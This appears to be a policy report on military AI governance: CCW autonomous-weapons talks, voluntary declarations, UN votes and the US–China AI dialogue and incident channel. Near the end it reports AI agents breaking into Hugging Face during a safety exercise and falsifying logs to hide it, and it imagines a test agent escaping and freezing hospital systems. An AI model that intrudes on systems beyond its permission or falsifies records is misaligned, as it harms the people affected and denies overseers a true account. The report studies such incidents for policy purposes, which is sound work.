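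*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so its account of motives needs some caution, but its sequence of drafts matches news agency reports. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around all the operative parts to show that they were in dispute. On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, that would mainly codify existing law.

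Delegates gathered around Russia's representative before midnight, and the talks continued into the early morning. Løvold heard that the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions that would let it accept negotiations of any kind. At about two in the morning, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and the mandate's supporters kept giving way. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

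The members adopted that version. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years and report in 2028. It may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, according to Anews, but the members would have to agree by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

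The change of verb probably matters less than campaigners suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which Russia itself had proposed, and the committee's work led to a treaty. The word "convention" made that committee's aim clear, and the Geneva mandate contains nothing as clear. Even so, an open mandate can lead to a binding agreement. In 2002 the CCW's members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosives left behind by war, without saying whether it would be binding. They adopted a binding protocol a year later, but unexploded shells had little military value to any great power.

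Russia was not the only obstacle. One diplomat told AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that others were behind Russia, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Under the consensus rule, a government that dislikes a treaty can stay fairly quiet while a less popular one objects. If Russia changed its policy, the talks might therefore progress less than the events of that night suggest, because the United States would then have to object itself.

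### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules say that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, and attacks whose civilian harm is out of proportion to the military gain. Machines do not fire out of fear or revenge, and Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that several military powers also think more precise weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

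The ICRC accepts that existing law applies but doubts that armies can follow it if they cannot predict or limit what a weapon will do. Whether an attack harms civilians disproportionately depends on what it achieves and who is nearby at the time. If a drone sent over farmland finds a tank beside a school, someone has to judge whether the attack would be proportionate, but the officer who sent the drone made no judgment about the school. Austria adds that without a common rule, countries will interpret the law differently.

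The two sides disagree most about what humanitarian law already requires. American officials say it does not demand human control as such, while supporters of a treaty think that duties written for commanders assume a person will carry them out. If the supporters are right, a protocol would only state what armies must already do, and the United States would have less reason to refuse it. If the law does not require human control, it lacks the protection supporters want, which gives them a reason to write a new rule and armies a reason to resist one. It is hard to argue that the law is sufficient but does not require human control, unless one thinks such control is unnecessary.

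A second argument is that rules would be premature because nobody has settled what an autonomous weapon is. This argument weakened in September, when the expert group agreed on a description that the American delegate praised as flexible and clear. He said the group still needed time to work out how the law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. These gaps are real, but the group had already spent years on such questions, and Panama's delegate suggested it meet for no more than five days a year if it was only going to repeat them.

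The need for flexibility is the hardest argument to answer. India's delegate said that countries "inhabit different security realities". Ukraine, for example, faces constant jamming, which makes drones that need no radio link especially valuable. The two-part rule would allow such a drone to attack tanks, within limits, but not infantry, even though soldiers are lawful targets and an artillery crew may shell them without seeing them. Supporters can answer that a machine may not recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. But a shell cannot recognise him either, so their objection rests partly on the moral view that no machine should choose which person to kill. Guterres calls this a "moral red line". Governments at war may agree but still refuse to act on that view before others do.

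The two sides also disagree about whether these weapons are already in use. Stop Killer Robots says armies have tested or deployed them, including in Ukraine, while experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. Outsiders can seldom tell from a strike whether the weapon was acting autonomously.

### A treaty without the consensus rule

Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem must go elsewhere. One option remains within the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of its members can have the UN convene a conference, open to all states, to consider a new protocol, and Panama's delegate raised this possibility in September. The convention has 128 members, so a majority is 65. By August 2026, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), but some of them would hesitate to use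 the article against Russia and the United States. A single state might also still be able to block a protocol at the conference, because Article 8 requires protocols to be adopted "in the same manner" as the original convention, which states negotiated by consensus.

The other route is to negotiate a separate treaty, as states have done twice after CCW talks achieved less than they wanted. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The negotiating rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so the governments could refuse when the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea. In 2006 CCW members failed to agree on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, and Norway began a similar process. Governments adopted the resulting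 treaty in Dublin in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

The landmine treaty led its members to destroy more than 50 million stored mines, and the number of countries producing mines fell from about 50 to about a dozen. It also seems to have influenced some non-members. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. The treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint, because Congress had stopped American exports in 1992, five years before the treaty. American policy was also easy to reverse. Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022 but then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

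The cluster munitions treaty had a similar effect on business. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the weapons in 2016, citing a political climate that made foreign sales hard to approve. But the American government still had stocks and gave some to Ukraine in 2023. Russia, which had accepted no such limits, used both landmines and cluster munitions heavily. Its invasion of Ukraine also led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to leave the landmine treaty, and Lithuania to leave the one on cluster munitions.

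These precedents suggest that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable and harder to buy even if the military powers don't join, as long as those powers can do without the weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons would start from a worse position. Mines and cluster munitions were old weapons with known victims, and photographs of injured children did much to build support for banning them. Armies expect autonomy to become more useful each year, and a victim's injuries do not show whether software chose the target. Opponents of a ban can also cite the cluster munitions treaty as a case in which automatic targeting made a weapon more acceptable. The treaty exempts some munitions with a few heavy bomblets that each detect and attack a single target, because its negotiators thought they would leave fewer unexploded bombs among civilians.

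A separate treaty could still do some things that the Geneva talks cannot. It could cover the use of these weapons by police and border guards, whereas the CCW deals only with armed conflict. Stop Killer Robots' *The Way Forward* (2022) argued that a new process could also draw on human rights law and ethics, while some states in the CCW insist on discussing only humanitarian law. Members could agree not to export banned weapons or help anyone else make them. This would matter if they included countries that make sensors, chips or guidance software. However, most such parts also have civilian uses, and Japan and South Korea, two obvious suppliers, have resisted binding rules.

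South Africa's delegate, however, warned that moving the talks would deepen divisions, even though her country wants negotiations. Russia, India and South Korea also want to keep the subject in the CCW. Keeping it there suits governments that dislike limits, but South Africa's worry is fair, because a move would give the states most likely to use these weapons one less reason to discuss them. The November mandate also makes a move before 2028 less likely, since cautious supporters such as France and Germany can say that the expert group should finish first. If they wait, armies will have two more years to buy weapons that they would then have to give up under a treaty.

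## Voluntary rules for military AI

Since 2023, governments that could not agree on a treaty in Geneva have endorsed several voluntary texts on military AI. These texts cover weapons as well as other military uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence, planning supplies and suggesting targets to officers, most of which lie outside the Geneva talks. Voluntary texts also do not require consensus, because willing governments can publish them without the others.

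### The American declaration

In February 2023 the US State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. That November it published a revised version with ten measures. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* prints the revised version with a commentary. States that endorse the declaration say they will check whether new AI systems are lawful, and that senior officials will oversee those with serious consequences. They also say they will test systems throughout their lives, be able to switch off any that do not work as intended, and train users to understand the systems' limits.

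Suppose an army buys software that picks out possible targets in drone footage. If the army followed the declaration, its lawyers would check the software before anyone used it, and its officers would learn the conditions in which it makes mistakes, perhaps in fog or at dusk. Engineers would test it again after updates and keep records that the army's own staff could audit. But the declaration does not limit how many targets the software may suggest or how quickly an officer may approve them, and nobody outside the army would see the records.

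The first version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) had twelve measures, one of which said that states should "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped that measure from the November version, along with the Pentagon's phrase about appropriate human judgment, which had appeared in a measure on the care personnel should take. Most governments that might endorse the declaration have no nuclear weapons, so the nuclear measure may have seemed to bring more difficulty than benefit. Dropping it did not change American policy, because the United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022. But the declaration lost its only rule on nuclear weapons, where a mistake in using AI could do the most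 damage.

Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports 47 endorsing states soon after the revision, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 54 by March 2024. That month the State Department hosted participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups. Most endorsers were American allies or partners, though the State Department also listed Libya and Malawi. China, Russia and India were not among the endorsers.

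The Trump administration does not seem to have formally withdrawn the declaration, but it has shown little interest in promoting it. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy for "military AI dominance". The department now treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend, and tells officials to buy AI on terms that permit any lawful use.

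Some of the declaration's substance survives in American rules. The Pentagon still has its directive on autonomous weapons, and a presidential memorandum requires that commanders be able to monitor and correct AI systems, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS wants the directive to cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. Otherwise, an AI program that assigns targets to a hundred ordinary drones might escape the checks that apply to one autonomous drone.

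### Three summits and fewer signatures

The State Department launched its declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Dutch government hosted in The Hague. South Korea and Spain hosted the next two.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
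| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, which carries a Reuters report, does not include China among the endorsers of either earlier text, but China did endorse the one from The Hague.

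The Call to Action mostly invited governments to write national policies and keep talking to companies and researchers. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and restored the principle the Americans had dropped, that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint, and gave no detailed explanation. The sentence on nuclear weapons may have been one reason, although Xi accepted a narrower version with Biden two months later. China may have objected less to the principle than to accepting it in a text that American allies had written.

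Of the 85 countries that attended the A Coruña meeting, 35 endorsed a list of 20 principles. These affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, tests and training. States would also tell each other how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", an exception that could let a government withhold almost anything. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine.

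The United States did not explain its refusal in detail either, but the refusal fits the administration's wider hostility to international rules on AI. An American diplomat told the UN that same month that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" (AP, 2026). Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, adds that tensions between Washington and Europe made some other countries hesitate to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, thought some governments disliked endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

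If Afina is right, more specific promises drive away signatories, so voluntary texts face a version of the problem that weakens treaties under the consensus rule. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit and thinks any future one should aim for more than another document.

### The votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly. In 2024 the United States was one of the sponsors of their resolution, according to the UN General Assembly record. A year later the two countries proposed another resolution, and Mexico proposed one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the votes of 1 December 2025:

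| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear powers against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |

The first resolution only set up informal exchanges in Geneva, to be followed by what UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, calls a "factual summary" written by UN officials. The United States had backed similar work a year earlier, so its vote against the resolution reflects the change of president more than the text. The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

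The nuclear resolution demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states and some of their allies opposed the resolution or abstained, which Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* calls a sign of "grave danger".

That reading is too alarming, at least for the United States, Britain and France, which had promised human control three years earlier. The resolution covered whole systems, including the networks that carry warnings and orders, and placed its demand in the context of disarmament. Governments that would never let software launch a missile might still reject General Assembly instructions on how to run their early-warning systems. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the resolution.

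The refusal still means that countries without nuclear weapons have a promise from some nuclear powers but no common text to hold all of them to. At a December 2026 conference that no nuclear power attended, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

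### Whether armies changed anything

There is little evidence that these texts changed what armies do. Many of their measures were things the endorsing governments already did or had to do. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and Britain published its policy on military AI in 2022, both before the 2023 declaration. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires its members to review whether new weapons are lawful.

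Japan is a more promising example. In June 2025 its defence ministry published guidelines for developing military equipment that uses AI. Under them, the ministry sorts projects by risk and puts the riskier ones through legal and technical reviews, much as the declaration and the Seoul blueprint, both endorsed by Japan, recommend. But Japan was also buying more AI at the time and needed a way to judge it, so it might have published the guidelines anyway. Better evidence of the texts' influence would be a government changing or cancelling a weapon after a review it had introduced because of one of them, but no government seems to have announced such a case.

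The summit documents also suggest slow progress. Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) states that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles from the earlier summits. Putting them into practice was still a task for the future three years after the summit in The Hague. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, ran sessions at A Coruña on how to do it.

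The texts have had a clearer effect on diplomacy. Two summit hosts wrote the UN resolutions, which led to the Secretary-General's first report on military AI and then to the June meeting. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin find in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international efforts on the subject became broader and deeper during 2025.

### The American build-up

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic weapons across the armed forces (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), which draws on the Department of War's account, gives 1 October 2027 as the target date. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon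 Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Trump can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth described may need a new law. The command is separate from a smaller body with the same name that U.S. Southern Command announced in April (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly 240 times the roughly $226 million the group had previously received (Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026)). Congress does not have to grant the request. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Army plans to prioritize autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and mine-clearing systems and to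 field them by fiscal 2028.

The build-up has been uneven. A month before Hegseth's speech, officials said an Army unit in Europe specialising in drones had orders to become ordinary infantry again, according to AP's *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals*.

None of this necessarily breaks the Political Declaration, which covers how armies develop and use AI but does not limit how much they buy. The Army's plan to add drone and robotics specialists to its units fits the declaration's measure on training. Conflict is more likely over testing. Hegseth wants to try out new systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat, then quickly buy more of those that work. An army could do that after thorough tests at home, or it could use combat in place of some of those tests, and foreign governments could not tell which it had done.

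### First step or substitute

Supporters of voluntary texts hope these will gradually become law, as the principles on outer space did. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of those principles in 1963 without a dissenting vote, and four years later much of it was incorporated into the Outer Space Treaty. But both superpowers had supported the declaration from the start, and neither had yet found much military use for what the declaration ruled out.

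The voluntary rules on state hacking are a less encouraging precedent. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a set of norms, one of which was not to damage another country's critical infrastructure. The UN General Assembly endorsed their work that December. The same month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. No treaty has since made the norms binding.

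As a subject for voluntary rules, military AI looks more like hacking than like outer space in 1963. Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters at A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wants responsible limits but fears accepting them while its rivals do not. A voluntary promise that nobody can check does little to remove that fear.

Critics worry that governments will sign voluntary texts instead of a treaty. There is some evidence for this. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey endorsed the Pathways to Action from A Coruña, and nine months later all four were reportedly resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. But they might have resisted such rules anyway. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the same text and were among the seven countries that proposed negotiating binding rules, so endorsing voluntary principles does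 not seem to have weakened their support for a treaty.

The United States fits the critics' theory only in part. In Geneva it proposed five more years of work on voluntary guidelines, which looks like an attempt to substitute them for a treaty. Yet it had refused the voluntary text at A Coruña in February and voted against a UN resolution that did little more than arrange a meeting. Both would have suited a government looking for a harmless alternative to a treaty.

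## US–China government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña text in February 2026, but by September they had agreed to hold their own AI dialogue. In bilateral talks, they can reach agreements without anyone else's consent. However, each government publishes its own account of each meeting and can leave out whatever doesn't suit it, so outsiders can be confident about what the two agreed only where the accounts match.

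### Biden and Xi

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments, and China's foreign ministry listed an AI dialogue among the results. Neither said what the talks would cover. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither government announced such a promise.

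The two accounts differed on chips. The United States had tightened its chip export controls a month earlier. In the Chinese account, Xi told Biden that suppressing China's technology was an attempt to contain its development. In the American account, Biden said the United States would keep preventing others from using advanced American technology to undermine US security.

Officials held the first round of the dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House described an exchange about AI safety and said it had also raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. Beijing said it had protested against American "restrictions and suppression". MacCarthy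 and Schonander describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but neither government gave that impression in public. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

The United States did get one promise from Xi. In May 2024, an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match a pledge by the United States, Britain and France that humans would control any use of nuclear weapons. China did so in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Xi and Biden jointly affirmed the need for such control (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). The American and Chinese accounts closely agreed on this point.

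The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes this from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders. Suppose an American early-warning program wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends a response within eight minutes. If the president believes it and fires, a human has made the decision and the United States has kept its promise. A promise that covered warning systems would have to specify how far officers may rely on software, and the presidents did not attempt this in Lima.

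### A dialogue and a channel

Trump's return to office ended the Geneva format. When he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the two leaders did not discuss it in depth and that no talks followed.

By the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two sides were considering a shorter agenda. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that it had narrowed to three risks, one of them the unexpected failure of AI systems. The summit produced only an agreement to talk, and the two governments described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance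 for the benefit of the world, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo's description could cover almost any AI issue, a much wider scope than Bessent's, which could be limited to keeping models secure.

In July Asia Times (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side, which Trump confirmed two days later. It is an unusual job for a treasury secretary. Bessent also handles trade with China, and his main Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, does the same for Beijing. The two men met at a bank's offices in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September. There the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each government would tell the other about AI incidents that affected national security, as Lonergan (2026) describes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

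The US and Chinese accounts of the September summit matched more closely than their accounts of any meeting since Lima. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these together as the seventh of eight items.

The remaining differences between the two governments' accounts were small but awkward. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list calls it AI throughout. The White House wanted the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese list puts it in November. Chinese officials also published remarks by Xi that went beyond the agreed items. Hindustan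 Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi told Trump that AI had to stay under human control and that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other.

Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of enforcement or verification. Both began as civilian arrangements. The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua reports this agreement after the numbered list, apart from the AI item. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might help keep disputes from escalating.

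### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not say that Trump accepted this proposal. Xi's wording would cover both civilian and military AI, but it did not single out military uses.

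Trump gave his version at the White House the next day, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to WGCU, nobody explained what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. He may have changed his mind partly for domestic reasons, because a series of technical outages had just led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

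Bessent's account was the most specific, and it contained two different rules. A Reuters report on AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A general who ordered an offensive and then let drones choose their own targets for a month would follow the second rule but break the first. Bessent told CNBC that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", so he probably meant the second, narrower rule.

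All three men may have described the same conversation honestly. Xi could have repeated his general formula and the Americans could have understood it as a promise about armies. Or he could have agreed to a military rule in private and chosen not to publish it. The second possibility is plausible because China's defence ministry had already said in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Accepting Bessent's rule would therefore have required no change in China's declared policy, which makes his account easier to believe but the promise less significant.

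Both governments had put the nuclear promise in writing within a day, but several days after Shenzhen, VOA reported that the military promise had still not appeared in any written statement. The evidence shows only that both presidents say they favour human control of AI, and that an American official says they applied this to major military action.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He thinks China's army wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies. If so, it has a reason to keep those limits vague.

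It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, The Straits Times reported. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of specialists, and the two may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Four days after the summit, the Brookings Institution held a public discussion on how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel, according to its announcement, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). If the specialists did not meet, the only part of the agreement that could have produced technical results by the end of the year has been delayed.

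### What the incident channel still needs

The channel's status was also uncertain. Bessent did not say in his 10 November speech whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

The two governments must first decide which incidents to report. Berkowitz notes that they have not explained what would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a power company's network and did nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Yet between rivals this may be the more dangerous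 case, because it looks exactly like espionage in preparation for war. Triolo's threshold would also produce far more alerts, and officials who receive one every week may stop reading them closely.

A government cannot report an incident it hasn't heard about. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents to their government. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A duty to report within an hour would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. Companies would also need a duty to monitor their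 agents.

Existing reporting rules are poorly suited to this purpose. New York's limit of about 72 hours is too slow for a crisis, and the reports go to the state government. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. But those duties fall on the organisation whose own network is affected. A developer whose agent is causing damage on someone else's network, perhaps in another country, might see nothing wrong with its own.

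Triolo also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. In the United States, that would probably mean CAISI. Its testers could understand an alert, but warning Beijing about a possible attack is also a diplomatic act, which they have no authority to carry out. If they had to clear every message with the White House, the warning might arrive too late.

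Finally, each government must be able to send a warning without giving away too much. A warning may reveal which weakness the agent used, how the company's safeguards failed, or how closely an intelligence service was watching. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful even in periods of tension, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

### One alert from start to finish

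Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a closed copy of a computer network. The agent escapes and takes over servers belonging to a group of hospitals in Chengdu. The hospitals' records freeze, and surgeons postpone operations. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented computers in Virginia, the same trail an undercover American intelligence unit might have left.

Five hours later, the company's engineers notice strange activity and stop the agent. If the law allows them three days to report, they may spend the first day with their lawyers, but if it requires them to call a federal office within two hours, an officer on duty there knows by the seventh hour. The case meets both Chan's and Triolo's thresholds because a hospital has stopped working.

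In the first message, the officer needs to say only that a private company's agent entered a Chinese network at a certain time, that no part of the US government ordered this, that the company has stopped the agent, and that more information will follow. Chinese officials can compare the time and the network addresses with the hospitals' records. A match shows that Washington knows about the intrusion, but not that it was an accident, since an attacker would know the same facts. The message is more credible if it arrives before Beijing complains, and still more credible if the intrusions then stop everywhere.

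Next the Chinese ask how the agent got in, because other hospitals use the same software. The alert could fail here, because American hospitals may have the same weakness and an American spy agency may be using it elsewhere. The officer could send the names of the files the agent left behind, which would be enough to find other infected computers. The company could tell the software's maker about the weakness, so that everyone received the fix at the same time. The spy agency would then lose a tool, and someone senior to the duty officer would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

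Washington should also not expect a quick answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. She was writing about the existing military hotline, but the Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites her doubts in connection with AI. So the first message has to be useful even if it gets no reply.

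In the reverse case, a Chinese company's agent disables an American hospital, and an official in Beijing must decide whether to tell Washington. Members of Congress may use the admission to demand tighter chip controls, and Washington might sanction the company. The official will be tempted to say nothing if the Americans seem unlikely to trace the agent. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents like this from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel can help with accidents if admitting to one does not harm the sender too much, but a government that had ordered an attack would have little reason to use the channel honestly.

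### Chip rules three days before the summit

The US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips on Monday 16 November. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times. Xi still received Trump in Shenzhen that Thursday and proposed more coordination on AI safety.

Beijing has not always kept disputes apart in this way. In Geneva it brought export controls into the AI talks, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over US weapons sales to Taiwan. Its restraint in November is therefore some evidence that the AI dialogue can survive a new chip rule, but it covers only a few days when Xi was hosting a summit and wanted it to go well. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs will test how much strain the improved relationship can take.

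Washington could still link the two subjects by offering chips in return for limits on Chinese AI. American policy had seemed to be moving towards allowing more sales. Around the time of the May summit, the Commerce Department approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Analysts at Fudan University saw a shift from a blanket restriction to case-by-case approval. In November, Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

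If he is right, a licence for the H200 is worth little in a bargain. China would presumably give more for the newest chips, but Trump said he wanted to sell only "older" ones and would accept selling none. Trump also recognized that China will make its own chips if it can't buy American ones. Each year that it succeeds, Washington loses some of the leverage it has from selling or withholding chips.

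Members of Trump's cabinet disagreed about selling American chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured it, while Bessent, who leads the American side of the safety dialogue, is one of the main supporters of tight controls. His position may help him at home, since he is hard to accuse of being soft on China. It also means that Chinese officials hear about shared risks from a man who publicly defends the chip restrictions on their country.

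MacCarthy and Schonander argue for purely technical talks and explicitly reject trading more powerful chips for limits on China's open models. In trade negotiations between the same two governments, Beijing has made larger purchases of American farm goods depend on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods in each direction, so a delay in one holds up the other. A warning about a runaway AI agent should not be held up in this way. But the argument for separation is stronger for the warning channel, which requires little of either side and benefits both immediately, than for a limit on what China may develop or release. Beijing is unlikely to accept such a limit without getting something in return, and chips are among the few things it wants that Washington controls.

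### How each side reads the other

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two presidents agreed at the May summit to build their relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and they added "respect" in September. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then explained the terms, saying that fairness included rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). By that definition, American chip policy breaks the agreement. Bessent has never accepted the definition, and in his November speech he called for "balance and reciprocity" instead.

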